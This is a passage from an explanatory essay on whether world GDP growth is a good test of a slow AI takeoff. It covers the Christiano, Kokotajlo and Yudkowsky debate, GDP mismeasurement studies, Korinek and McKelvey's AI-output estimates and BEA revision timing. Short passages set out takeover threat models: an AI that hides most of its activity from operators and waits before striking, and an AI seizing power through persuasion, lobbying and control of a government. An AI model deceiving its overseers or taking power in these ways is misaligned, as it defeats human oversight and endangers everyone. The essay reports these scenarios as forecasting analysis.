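Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the rise of the European empires. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to follow its old trend. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that, if so, the equivalent of the colonial conquests would happen before growth accelerated.

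Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in Europe. Before industrialisation, extra output mostly went to feeding extra people, so population is a rough guide to output:

| Period | UK population growth per year | World population growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Christiano said that, scaled to modern speeds, this would be like US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with observers recognising a new era only at the end of the second doubling. That would be consistent with a slow takeoff.

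Kokotajlo answered with estimates of world output, in which growth before 1700 looks no faster than in some earlier centuries, but came to see the precedent as weaker support. Unlike the eight scenarios, the precedent depends heavily on measurement, because the order of events changes with the region and the reconstruction of the Middle Ages used. The population figures suggest that Europe's rise showed up late in world totals and earlier in British ones, though only when comparing centuries.

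Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, gave better evidence for a delay. In *The Economics of Growth*, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe how the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer each required costly reorganisation. Such a technology can lower output at first, while firms pay to adopt it.

Christiano still expected growth to come first. According to Kokotajlo, who discussed the essay with him, Christiano thought companies would develop AI products far faster than they had developed earlier technologies, so each version would have months or years to speed up the economy before a much better one arrived. Software does spread much faster than dynamos did, but it may not spread fast enough if the better version comes soon.

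### Why short timelines favour a "fast" verdict

Kokotajlo also argues that Christiano's test could misclassify the takeoff itself. In Kokotajlo's view, people want a slow takeoff because it would bring a favourable period before the point of no return. During that period, small failures would give warning, and many people would be alarmed. Several projects would share the lead, with AI systems that differed from one another, and the world would already be visibly strange. Two scenarios show how output growth can be a poor guide to whether such a period occurs.

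In one scenario, firms take years to adopt each new technology. Everyone can see AI advancing and earning money, and there are plenty of warnings, but superhuman AI arrives before the earlier inventions have spread. World growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without passing through 30 percent. This takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test, although people had years to prepare.

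In the other, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy but persuasive enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return passes quickly. Because computing power is scarce and officials restrict the AI, output later doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow under the test.

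More recently, Kokotajlo has argued that takeoff will probably count as "fast" under the test simply because superintelligence is near. He expects world output to double within a year of superintelligence arriving. Takeoff can then count as slow only if weaker systems have already doubled the economy, and a few years is very little time for that. Suppose superintelligence is four years away, and growth stays at 3 percent for the first two years while weaker AI spreads. For output to double in time, growth would have to average 37 percent a year over the other two.

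So the answer depends on both how smoothly AI improves and how long people wait before building superintelligence. In a 2026 scenario by Kokotajlo's team, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work. Such a treaty could turn a fast takeoff into a slow one by Christiano's definition, with no change in the technology.

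### Regulation as a limit on growth

In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because he thought regulation would limit AI's economic effects before then. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour would save almost no time, because most of the time goes to testing and approval. Laws that stop people from building houses would also stop robots from building them. Flawless machine translation would remove the language barrier to trade and migration but not the legal barriers. Yudkowsky thought that only AI capable of getting around governments would transform the economy, and that such AI would already be dangerous enough to end the world.

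*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports an even starker version of this view, in which AI may end the world before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars. This could happen because governments can delay approving the cars for years, while AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone's approval.

Medicine shows how large the obstacle can be. The cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 per patient to $500,000, according to the medical news outlet STAT. AI that finds promising drugs more cheaply does little to reduce that cost.

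If regulation kept sectors with 40 percent of spending growing at 2 percent a year, the remaining sectors would have to grow about 30 percent a year for the whole economy to reach the 19 percent that a four-year doubling requires. GDP would correctly leave out houses and medicines that were never produced, but it would be a poor guide to what AI could do. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests finding other measures for a world where very strong AI tools do not make everybody rich. It also suggests that the forces keeping AI out of housing probably would not keep it out of safety research, so people could still have time to use weaker AI to make stronger AI safer even if the economy grew little.

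Christiano answered that much of the economy could be improved, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to build, but it would be odd if all of them did. Another commenter similarly argued that voters may tolerate rules that cost them a fraction of 2 percent growth, but not rules that leave them behind a neighbour growing 20 or 30 percent a year.

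Yudkowsky replied that rich countries already consistently copy one another's mistakes, for example by all rejecting open borders. But no country has had to watch a rival's economy double in four years because it rejected migrants. Regulation seems unlikely to hold back world growth permanently, but it could easily do so for five years. If Kokotajlo is right about timelines, that is long enough for the decisive events to happen before GDP moves.

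Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow 10 percent in some year before any AI catastrophe, but conceded that this "might be too late to be helpful".

### Does power require a large economy?

Christiano chose output as a measure partly because it indicates military strength. If AI can't take over without a large productive base, output should rise before a takeover. Christiano also expected anyone close to a decisive military advantage to face rivals who had already gained a slightly smaller one.

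Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether a small difference in ability must have a small effect. Yudkowsky's counterexample was an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing. Its operators would catch it if it struck, so it would behave well and wait, whereas an AI that can hide everything might strike immediately. A nuclear reactor has a similar threshold. The reaction dies out when each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grows exponentially at 1.001.

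Kokotajlo denies that a takeover requires a large advantage at the start. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years with a few hundred Spaniards, but most of the soldiers who fought for him were local allies, so he relied on a large productive base that belonged to other people. An AI with political influence could do the same, while one that had to fight a modern state without human allies would need its own factories. The productive-base argument is therefore a good reply to the scenario of open military conquest but a weak one to scenarios of persuasion, lobbying and control of a government.

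Some forecasters expect very fast growth without any sudden leap in AI's abilities. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company to automate all work, predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) that the economy would eventually double every year. But they thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was implausible. If AI becomes powerful mainly by spreading through the economy, it is sensible to watch output.

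A smaller fix is to use the leading country's GDP. If a country that produces a quarter of world output doubled its output in a year while the rest of the world grew 3 percent, world output would grow only 27 percent. Kokotajlo agrees that growth would probably accelerate first in a few advanced countries and that their GDP is the better measure. Using it would remove the delay while growth spreads abroad, but most of the eight scenarios could still happen before growth rises anywhere.

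### What to watch instead

Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better guide than world output. Share prices can rise years before profits do, but they can also rise for other reasons. Yudkowsky pointed out that the prices of Tesla shares and Bitcoin soared without much effect on steel production or housing.

People who expect AI to improve itself would rather know how much AI research it can do. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposed watching for the point when AI doubles the productivity of the whole research effort, people and machines together. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He suggested measuring progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky doubted that this would capture anything important, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of "real" AI progress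 would be. The companies doing the research also own much of the evidence and can choose what to publish.

*AI Timelines* (2023) uses a broader milestone, the date when AI could do 99 percent of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. The milestone depends on what AI could do, not on what employers use it for, so delays in adoption do not affect it and employment surveys cannot confirm that it has been reached.

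Energy use is easier to observe. Kokotajlo's median date for humanity to use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023 was 2031, while Erdil's was 2177. An increase that large would settle most arguments about takeoff, but only long after the point of no return. Data centres' electricity use should rise sooner. They used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, and their consumption had grown 12 percent a year over the previous five years. This total includes ordinary computing, and it can miss growth in AI when chips become more efficient. If new chips do ten times as much work with the same power, AI can expand tenfold without using more electricity.

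AI revenue has grown much faster, with Anthropic's reportedly nearing $45 billion a year by May 2026. Revenue is hard to fake for long, but it measures what companies can charge. Yudkowsky noted that competition could keep a company's earnings far below the value of its product, so revenue might barely change when the product improved. A company that kept its best model for its own research would earn nothing from it directly.

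Measures of the "AI economy" are meant to count the work AI does. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes research by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada that finds the US AI economy growing 2,000 percent a year, or 21-fold. The revenue of the largest companies has not grown nearly that fast, so much of the increase presumably comes from the falling price of a given amount of AI work. The figure would then depend on how the economists adjusted prices for quality. Growth this fast could also leave GDP almost unchanged. An industry with 0.1 percent of spending that grew 21-fold in a year would add about 0.3 percentage points to the growth of a smoothly chained index.

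## Whether measurement error could hide an AI jump

In most of Kokotajlo's scenarios, growth stays normal because the economy has not changed yet. Growth could also look normal because the statistics were wrong. Output that doubles in four years grows 19 percent a year, so if published growth stayed at 3 percent, the statistics would have to understate growth by 16 percentage points a year.

No past estimate of measurement error is close to large enough to hide an AI jump. Groshen and colleagues estimate a total error of 0.4 percentage points from new and better products, one-fortieth of what would be needed. Adding the estimates for discontinued products, Facebook and other free content brings the total to little more than 1 point, and some of these estimates overlap. The Boskin Commission estimated the error in consumer price inflation at 1.1 points.

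Apart from free services, the missing output would already be in nominal GDP, so the error would have to be in the deflator. If nominal GDP grew 5 percent and the deflator rose 2 percent, published real growth would be about 3 percent. For true growth to be 19 percent, average prices would have to be falling about 12 percent a year while statisticians reported 2 percent inflation.

### The productivity slowdown after 2004

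The best evidence on how large such errors can get comes from an earlier dispute over US productivity. Labour productivity growth fell by more than half after 2004, just as smartphones, online video and social networks were spreading. Some economists suspected that productivity was still growing quickly and that the statistics understated its growth.

Measurement error can explain a slowdown in measured growth only if the error grew. If statisticians miss 1 percentage point of growth every year, true growth slows by the same amount as measured growth.

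Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, first checked whether a shift towards services that are hard to measure could explain the productivity slowdown. Holding each industry's weight at its 1987 level made almost no difference to the slowdown. About two-thirds of industries slowed, and the slowdown was pronounced in wholesale and retail trade, which statisticians measure fairly well.

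They then replaced the official price indexes for information technology with indexes from research studies. Between 2004 and 2014, the official index for computers fell 6.6 percent a year and the replacement fell 18.6 percent. For communications equipment, the figures were 2.7 and 10.3 percent. They also made rougher corrections for software and specialised equipment, and added business spending on intangibles such as training and reorganisation, which GDP does not count as investment.

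| US labour productivity growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 | Slowdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.26% | 1.44% | 1.82 |
| With new prices for computers and communications equipment | 3.53% | 1.57% | 1.96 |
| Also correcting software and specialised equipment | 3.64% | 1.63% | 2.01 |
| Also adding intangibles | 3.75% | 1.62% | 2.13 |

The corrections raise growth in both periods, but they raise it more in the first, so the slowdown gets worse. The error in computer prices had grown, but it distorted GDP less because production had moved abroad. Computers and communications equipment made in the United States fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014.

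Other possible errors are also small. Correcting for online shopping, better internet access, fracking and the move of factories overseas lowers growth by about 0.1 points before 2004 and raises it by about 0.1 points afterwards. Assuming that software prices fell 5 points a year faster than reported since 2004 adds only 0.1 points. Free digital services might be worth 0.3 points a year. Byrne and colleagues would leave these out of GDP because people produce most of the benefit with their own leisure time, but including them would still leave most of the slowdown unexplained.

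Total factor productivity is even harder to rescue this way. If statisticians miss q points of annual growth in investment goods, they understate output, but they also understate the capital that produces it. Over the long run, in an economy without trade, correcting the mistake changes TFP growth by

$$(s_I - s_K)\,q$$

where s_I is investment's share of output and s_K is capital's share of income. Suppose these are 20 and 30 percent, and statisticians miss 10 points. True output grows 2 points faster than they report, but capital contributes 3 points more, so TFP growth is 1 point lower than reported. The same would apply to AI servers and models that businesses use as capital.

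### Syverson's four tests

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) first estimated how much output would have to be missing from GDP for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, US GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. Syverson then used four tests to examine whether digital technology could account for that missing output.

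The first compared countries. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from an average of 2.6 percent a year to 1.4 percent. If badly measured digital technology were responsible, the slowdown should have been larger where people used or produced more of it. Among 25 countries, the size of the slowdown was unrelated to the share of households with broadband. Among 24 countries, it had no significant relationship with the digital industries' share of the economy, and the weak pattern there came from Ireland alone.

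The second test added up what the internet was worth to its users beyond what they paid. Most estimates, updated to 2015, came to between $17 billion and $132 billion. The largest was a gain of $842 billion since 2004, still less than a third of the missing output. It assumed that the internet was worth 3 percent of people's income and leisure combined, with leisure time valued at their average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour. The version published in 2017 raises the missing output to $3 trillion. Its largest estimate is close to $1 trillion, according to the American Economic Association's *Is digital "dark matter" skewing our GDP statistics?* (2017).

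The third test calculated how fast the digital industries would have had to grow to account for all the missing output. They made up only 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004, and their measured real output rose 64 percent by 2015. It would have had to rise nearly fivefold, with almost no extra workers.

The last test used national income. Income and GDP are equal in principle, but recorded income might exceed recorded GDP if companies paid people to make products and then gave the products away. Income did exceed GDP by about 0.4 percent a year between 2005 and 2014. Free products do not easily explain this gap, because it opened in 1998, when productivity was growing quickly, and the extra income went to profits while labour's share fell.

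Syverson considered none of the tests decisive alone, and broadband access is a crude measure of how much a country gains from digital technology. But the tests use different data and reach the same conclusion. Together with the corrected price indexes, they are strong evidence that the errors were real but far too small to explain the slowdown. Hiding an AI jump would require an error about nine times as large as the one both studies looked for and did not find.

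### How Korinek and McKelvey measure AI output

Korinek and McKelvey accept these findings and do not claim that errors in measuring AI are already large enough to change headline growth materially. They think the errors could become much larger. Their May 2026 paper is the source of the estimate that US AI output is growing more than 2,000 percent a year, which they calculate in five steps:

1. They start with projections of the electricity that AI data centres use. From the power each type of chip draws, they work out how many hours the chips run.
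2. They multiply those hours by the price of renting each type of chip.
3. They assume that half the computing power goes to running models for users and half to training and research. Almost no data exist on the real split.
4. They adjust the half that serves users for quality, using the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price of a given amount of text from such a model falls 97 percent a year. But models write answers that are about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer falls 94 percent, or about 16-fold.
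5. They adjust the other half using an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given quality falls by about two-thirds a year.

Spending grew about 2.4-fold a year while prices fell 16-fold, so the output of models serving users grew about 39-fold. Training output grew about ninefold. The average of the two is 24-fold, or roughly 2,300 percent growth.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
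|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing power | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing power, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth of quality-adjusted AI output | | 2,290% | 2,271% |
| Nominal "AI GDP" | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |

They define AI GDP by imagining that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island. The island sells AI services, invests in new models, and imports electricity and labour. In 2025 it produced $164 billion of services and $110 billion of training and research, and paid $23 billion for imports, so its GDP was $251 billion. That is similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. The $164 billion is imputed as one and a half times the cost of the computing power, so it includes services that people use for free.

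Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia, also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The job is to lead research on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. The paper discloses this post and says that Korinek did the work as a professor and as a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Anthropic sells the kind of AI that the paper measures, so it helps that other researchers have estimated the same price trends.

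*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, compared with Korinek and McKelvey's 16-fold. Using the lower figures in the same calculation gives growth in AI output of roughly 950 to 1,570 percent.

Some of the price fall may also come from competition between sellers, and a seller that accepts a smaller margin has not produced anything more. Korinek and McKelvey therefore assume that profit margins hardly changed. Leaving prices out avoids this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running models with a given score on a science benchmark by a factor of 3.2 each year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. Combined with the tripling of computing power, this means output for users would have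 grown about tenfold a year instead of 39-fold. That is still extraordinary growth, but the headline figure depends heavily on the choice of price index.

### The upper bound for US growth

Most AI output is an intermediate input, so growth of 2,000 percent in the AI industry does not translate directly into GDP. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that it would have added at most 2 percentage points to US real growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. This upper bound assumes that every improvement in AI passes fully into the final products that businesses make with it. For example, if a law firm's AI becomes 16 times cheaper for the same performance, the firm's clients must receive the whole benefit, and the official statistics must miss it. Korinek and McKelvey say economists do not understand well how AI services turn into final goods.

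The bound also depends heavily on the index formula. If US GDP was about 28, 29 and 31 trillion dollars in the three years, a Fisher index with one step per year adds about 2 and 5 points, close to the published bound. A Törnqvist index, which averages each pair of years' spending shares, adds only 0.8 and 1.9 points. The formulas differ for the same reason as they did for the hundredfold jump in a single product.

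Even 4 points is a quarter of the 16 needed to hide a four-year doubling. But AI spending is growing quickly, and the size of the possible error grows with it. Suppose AI prices fall 94 percent a year and the official index misses the entire fall. AI would then need only about 5 percent of final spending for the error to reach 16 points:

$$0.05 \times \ln(1/0.06) \approx 0.14 \approx \ln(1.19/1.03)$$

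AI GDP was about 0.8 percent of US GDP in 2025. If it kept growing 145 percent a year, it would reach 5 percent in a little over two years. So past experience does not rule out an error of this size. But for such an error to occur, AI would have to become a large final product instead of mostly an input and an investment, its prices would have to keep collapsing, and statisticians would have to record none of the fall.

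### Benchmark gains and value to users

The main objection to the 2,000 percent figure is that better AI may not be worth proportionally more to the people who use it. Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power may be valuable only up to a point. If a model already drafts routine letters perfectly, someone who uses it only for that gains little when it can solve harder mathematics problems.

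Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic usefulness is uncertain, and that people use powerful models for simple tasks or use AI where it helps only slightly. They think that the figures show AI's potential for rapid economic impact, but that production statistics cannot show whether the economy will realise it. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of their paper, similarly treats the growth rates as signals of productive capacity, and proposes publishing a range of estimates instead of one.

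A price index accounts for diminishing value if it weights AI in line with current spending. If a firm spends $100 on AI for some task and the price falls 94 percent, the firm saves $94 on that task, however many times better the technology has become. The more serious problem is that two models with the same benchmark score may not be equally useful at work. If a cheap new model matches an expensive old one on tests but makes more mistakes with a company's actual documents, its customers have gained less than the index shows.

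Customers also do not always buy the cheapest model that meets a given standard. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of a fixed level of performance was falling, the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. Buyers who want the best model therefore may not see their costs fall. They get a better product instead, and its value is harder to estimate than a saving on the old one.

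### Does replacing labour make AI different?

Korinek and McKelvey expect larger errors because AI could replace human labour. Better semiconductors made workers and devices more productive, and free online services needed people's time and attention. In both cases, the gains depended on people, which limited how large they could become and therefore how much the statistics could miss. That limit weakens if AI can do first cognitive and then physical work by itself.

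Computers replaced labour too, including typists and filing clerks, so the new element would be a technology that took over nearly every task.

Replacing labour would also raise true output more reliably than it would raise the measurement error. If robots replace bakers and bake twice as many loaves, statisticians can count the loaves without knowing who baked them. Most of the error would be in things they cannot count or price well, such as public services valued at cost. If public services are a fifth of the economy, doubling their output on the same budget would hide about 15 percent growth. To hide that much every year for four years, AI would have to increase their output 16-fold, and a change that large in schools and hospitals would be hard to overlook even if it did not appear in GDP.

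Substitution matters more through its effect on spending. If AI easily replaces other things, its share of spending will grow as it gets cheaper, and so will the damage from an error in its price. Semiconductors caused little trouble partly because they mainly complemented other things. Korinek and McKelvey's explanation of why errors could grow is therefore plausible, but it doesn't establish that they will reach 16 points, because nobody knows whether AI's share will become large while its prices are still falling this fast.

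### Why hidden growth might appear abruptly

AI output can multiply without much effect on nominal GDP because its price falls almost as fast as its quantity rises. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to what the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth", in which a country produces more but gains nothing because the price of its exports falls so far. They expect this to change if AI becomes a close substitute for workers. Buyers would then compare its price with a human wage instead of the price of last year's model, and the price might stop falling or even rise.

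Under those conditions, AI prices would not fall, so an index that misses such falls would introduce no error. Growth in AI output would appear as growth in revenue, and the statistics would count it. If AI prices had held steady in 2025, the same growth in output would have raised AI GDP from $102 billion to about $2.8 trillion in one year, nearly a tenth of the US economy.

Prices could not hold steady for long at that pace. A second such year would take AI GDP to about $78 trillion, more than twice the whole US economy. Either prices would start falling again or the growth of AI output would slow sharply. A shortage of computing power could slow that growth, and Korinek and McKelvey see some sign of a shortage in rising prices for computing power and businesses' rapid adoption of AI programming tools. AI could therefore appear in GDP as a short burst, or as a slower rise as AI companies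 charged more for limited capacity.

Korinek and McKelvey worry most about governments that rely on GDP figures showing little change before the jump. A central bank could set interest rates for a slow-growing economy just before growth jumped. A finance ministry could plan ten years of spending around taxes on wages that AI was about to reduce. When published growth did jump, it would include only the new increase in output. Growth that the statistics had missed in earlier years would remain uncounted unless statisticians corrected the old price indexes.

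## How soon a jump would appear in published figures

If US growth jumped and statisticians captured it correctly, the first official evidence would appear about four months later. BEA publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends. Christiano's four-year doubling would take much longer to confirm, mostly because output needs years to double even at very high growth rates.

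### The publication timetable

BEA estimates each quarter's GDP several times as better data arrive. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, describe the sequence:

| Estimate | Timing | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 1 month after the quarter ends | Partial data, plus projections of recent trends where data are missing |
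| Second | 2 months after | Fuller monthly data and early results from a survey of service companies |
| Third | 3 months after | The full services survey |
| Annual update | Each September | Annual surveys and tax records, covering up to five past years |
| Comprehensive update | About every five years | New definitions, classifications and methods |

In early December 2026, the newest US figures covered July to September. BEA's *Release Schedule* gives 28 January 2027 as the date of the advance estimate for the final quarter of 2026. Government shutdowns can lengthen the wait. After the one in autumn 2025, BEA (2026) moved its second estimate for the last quarter of that year from 26 February to 13 March.

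Detailed records arrive much more slowly. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the September 2026 update would add business tax returns for 2023, because those for 2024 were not ready. If the delay stays the same, returns for 2026 will enter the accounts in 2029. The update would also change the deflator for consumer software, so BEA can revise price indexes years after the first estimate too.

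The International Monetary Fund (IMF) calculates world output by adding up national figures. It publishes the totals every April and October, with shorter updates in January and July. Many countries report later than the United States, so IMF staff fill the gaps with their own estimates. A world growth rate for the past year is therefore available within weeks of the year's end, but it is partly a forecast.

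Unofficial estimates appear sooner. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow model estimates the current quarter's growth from the monthly data already published. InsuranceNewsNet's *Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate 4.6 Percent* (2026), a copy of the GDPNow page, is dated 26 August, two months before BEA's first figure for the third quarter.

### How large revisions usually are

BEA first estimated that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. On 25 November it raised the figure to 4.3 percent, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been higher than it first thought. GDPNow's 4.6 percent was closer to the second estimate than BEA's first estimate was, though one quarter is weak evidence of which is usually more accurate.

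Growth estimates are also revised down. BEA (2026) first estimated growth of 1.4 percent for the last quarter of 2025, and its third estimate was 0.5 percent. According to BEA's list of releases, its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 went from 2.0 to 1.6 to 2.1 percent, and then to 2.5 percent in the annual update.

Fixler and colleagues calculated how much estimates of real GDP growth changed between 1999 and 2022. The standard deviation in the table measures how widely the revisions spread around their average.

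| Revision from the advance estimate | Average size, up or down (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To the second estimate | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| To the third estimate | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| To the latest estimate | 1.21 | 1.56 |

The 0.9-point revision in November 2026 was twice the average size but not extraordinary. Fixler and colleagues calculate that about nine in ten revisions from the advance to the second estimate should fall between −0.87 and +1.07 points.

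The third estimate is only slightly more accurate than the advance estimate. It still differs from the latest estimate by 1.19 percentage points on average, because the larger revisions come later, with annual data and new definitions. The full-year growth figure that BEA publishes in late March, with its third estimate for the fourth quarter, is more reliable. It differs from the latest figure by only 0.37 points on average, partly because errors in different quarters offset each other.

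Small revisions do not prove that GDP is accurate. Fixler and colleagues point out that nobody can observe its true value, so they can test only whether successive estimates agree. The estimates can agree closely and all be wrong if a price index misses the same improvement in AI every time.

### If growth jumped from 2 to 20 percent

Suppose US output has been growing 2 percent a year and starts growing 20 percent a year on 1 January 2027. Suppose also that the price indexes work properly and BEA collects accurate data.

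BEA's first estimate, in late April, would show growth of about 11 percent, not 20. Quarterly growth compares average output in one quarter with average output in the quarter before, which is roughly a comparison between mid-February and mid-November. Output grew at the old rate for half of that time and at the new rate for the other half:

$$\sqrt{1.02 \times 1.20} \approx 1.11$$

The full 20 percent would first appear in late July, in the estimate for April to June.

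| Publication date | Comparison | Growth shown |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2027 | January–March 2027 with the previous quarter | 11% a year |
| Late July 2027 | April–June 2027 with the previous quarter | 20% a year |
| January 2028 | 2027 with 2026 | 11% |
| January 2029 | 2028 with 2027 | 20% |
| January 2031 | Last quarter of 2030 with last quarter of 2026 | 103% in total |
| January 2032 | 2031 with 2027 | 107% in total |

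Ordinary revisions would be too small to erase the change. To bring 11 percent down to 2, BEA would have to revise its estimate by 9 points, nearly six times the standard deviation of revisions from the advance to the latest estimate. It would have to revise the July figure by 18 points.

The April estimate could still be too low, because BEA fills some gaps in its data with recent trends, which would reflect the slower growth before the jump. If BEA missed half of the extra growth, it would publish a figure of 6 or 7 percent. Many people would take that for an unusually good quarter, though that interpretation would be hard to defend by the end of July.

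Christiano's test would take much longer to meet. At 20 percent growth, output needs about 3.8 years to double, so it would reach twice its January 2027 level in October 2030. Quarterly figures would confirm the doubling in January 2031. Annual figures would take a year longer, because slow growth during 2026 would hold down the annual growth rate for 2027, so output in 2030 would be only 91 percent above output in 2026. The IMF publishes world output by the year, so even a jump that happened everywhere at once would not show up in its figures as a four-year doubling until early 2032.

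If growth jumped only in the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, and stayed at 3 percent elsewhere, world output would rise just 36 percent in four years.

People could conclude that something extraordinary was happening before the doubling was complete, because growth rates would provide evidence within seven months. The test would classify the takeoff only years afterwards, so it is useful for settling a bet but poorly suited to early warning.

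### If growth rose from 2 to 3 percent

A smaller acceleration is much harder to recognise because growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter for reasons unrelated to technology. Fixler and colleagues put the standard deviation of real quarterly growth at 5.2 percentage points for 1999 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. Suppose it is 2.5 points in calmer times.

Averaging over more quarters reduces the noise. The average of n independent quarters has a standard error, or typical error from chance alone, of 2.5 divided by the square root of n. A common rule of thumb treats a change as real when it is twice its standard error. For a rise in growth of d points, that requires

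$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 2.5}{d}\right)^2$$

| Rise in annual growth | Quarters needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 51 (about 13 years) |
| 1 point | 25 (about 6 years) |
| 3 points | 3 |
| 18 points | 1 |

The calculation underestimates how long small changes take to detect, because it treats quarters as independent when booms and recessions last for several quarters. Even by this calculation, economists using GDP alone would need more than a decade to confirm the 0.7 percentage points a year that Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add to productivity growth. They could not confirm Acemoglu's 0.06 points in any useful time. For an earlier answer, they would have to look at particular industries and firms.

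### The 2020 collapse and Ireland's boom

GDP has recorded abrupt changes before. In the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the country, US real GDP fell at an annual rate of 32.9 percent according to BEA's advance estimate and 31.4 percent according to its third. The 1.5-point revision was larger than usual but small compared with the fall. Fixler and colleagues say that the sudden stop and patchy recovery made measurement "extremely difficult", but the collapse was clear from the first estimate.

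The annual rate made the collapse look bigger than it was, because it shows how far output would fall if the same decline continued for a year. Output actually fell about 9 percent in the quarter. It then rose 7.5 percent in the third quarter, an annual rate of about 33 percent, but was still about 2 percent below its level before the collapse.

The country's productive capacity had not fallen by 9 percent either. The restaurants, aircraft and trained staff still existed but were idle. Labour productivity even rose, because so many of the jobs lost were in low-wage services. GDP correctly recorded a fall in production, but it was a badly misleading measure of what the economy could produce.

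Ireland's boom is more worrying for anyone who plans to watch GDP for signs of AI. In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that real GDP had grown 26.3 percent in 2015, up from its estimate of 7.8 percent four months earlier. That 18.5-point revision is at least as large as the jump from 2 to 20 percent in the example.

Employment had grown only a few percent, and Irish factories had not widely adopted any new technology. Multinational companies had moved the legal ownership of patents and other assets to Ireland. When a contractor abroad made a product using those patents, the sale could now count as an Irish export, even though the production had not moved. The economist Paul Krugman called the result "leprechaun economics". Irish statisticians have since published an alternative measure, modified gross national income, that removes much of the distortion.

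An AI model is also an asset that a company can transfer to a subsidiary in another country. If a large AI company did this, the GDP of a small host country could jump without any change in what AI was doing. In principle, other countries' GDP would fall by a similar amount, so the transfer would distort world output less than national GDP. The US economy is too large for one company's accounts to raise its growth by 18 points. But anyone using a single country's GDP as an early signal would also need to check employment, energy use and physical production.

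### The productivity J-curve

Relocated assets can make output seem to jump when it has not, but companies' investment in new ways of working can temporarily make productivity look worse as a technology begins to spread. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models this effect for general purpose technologies, such as electricity, computers and AI, which have uses throughout the economy.

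To benefit from such a technology, firms usually have to retrain staff, redesign their processes and invent new products. This work has value that lasts for years, so economists regard it as investment in intangible capital. The national accounts mostly do not treat it as investment, so they record the employees' hours as an input but leave out what those hours produced.

Suppose a company has 100 employees and sales of 10 million dollars a year. For the next two years, ten employees stop serving customers and work out how to use AI. Sales fall to 9 million a year, while the ten employees produce new methods worth 1 million a year. In the fourth year they return to their old jobs, and the company sells 11.5 million dollars' worth of services at unchanged prices. Like other capital, the new methods earn a return, which we assume is 0.4 million a year.

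| Year | Sales | New methods produced | Productivity as measured | Productivity corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | none | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | $11.5 million | none | 115 | 111 |

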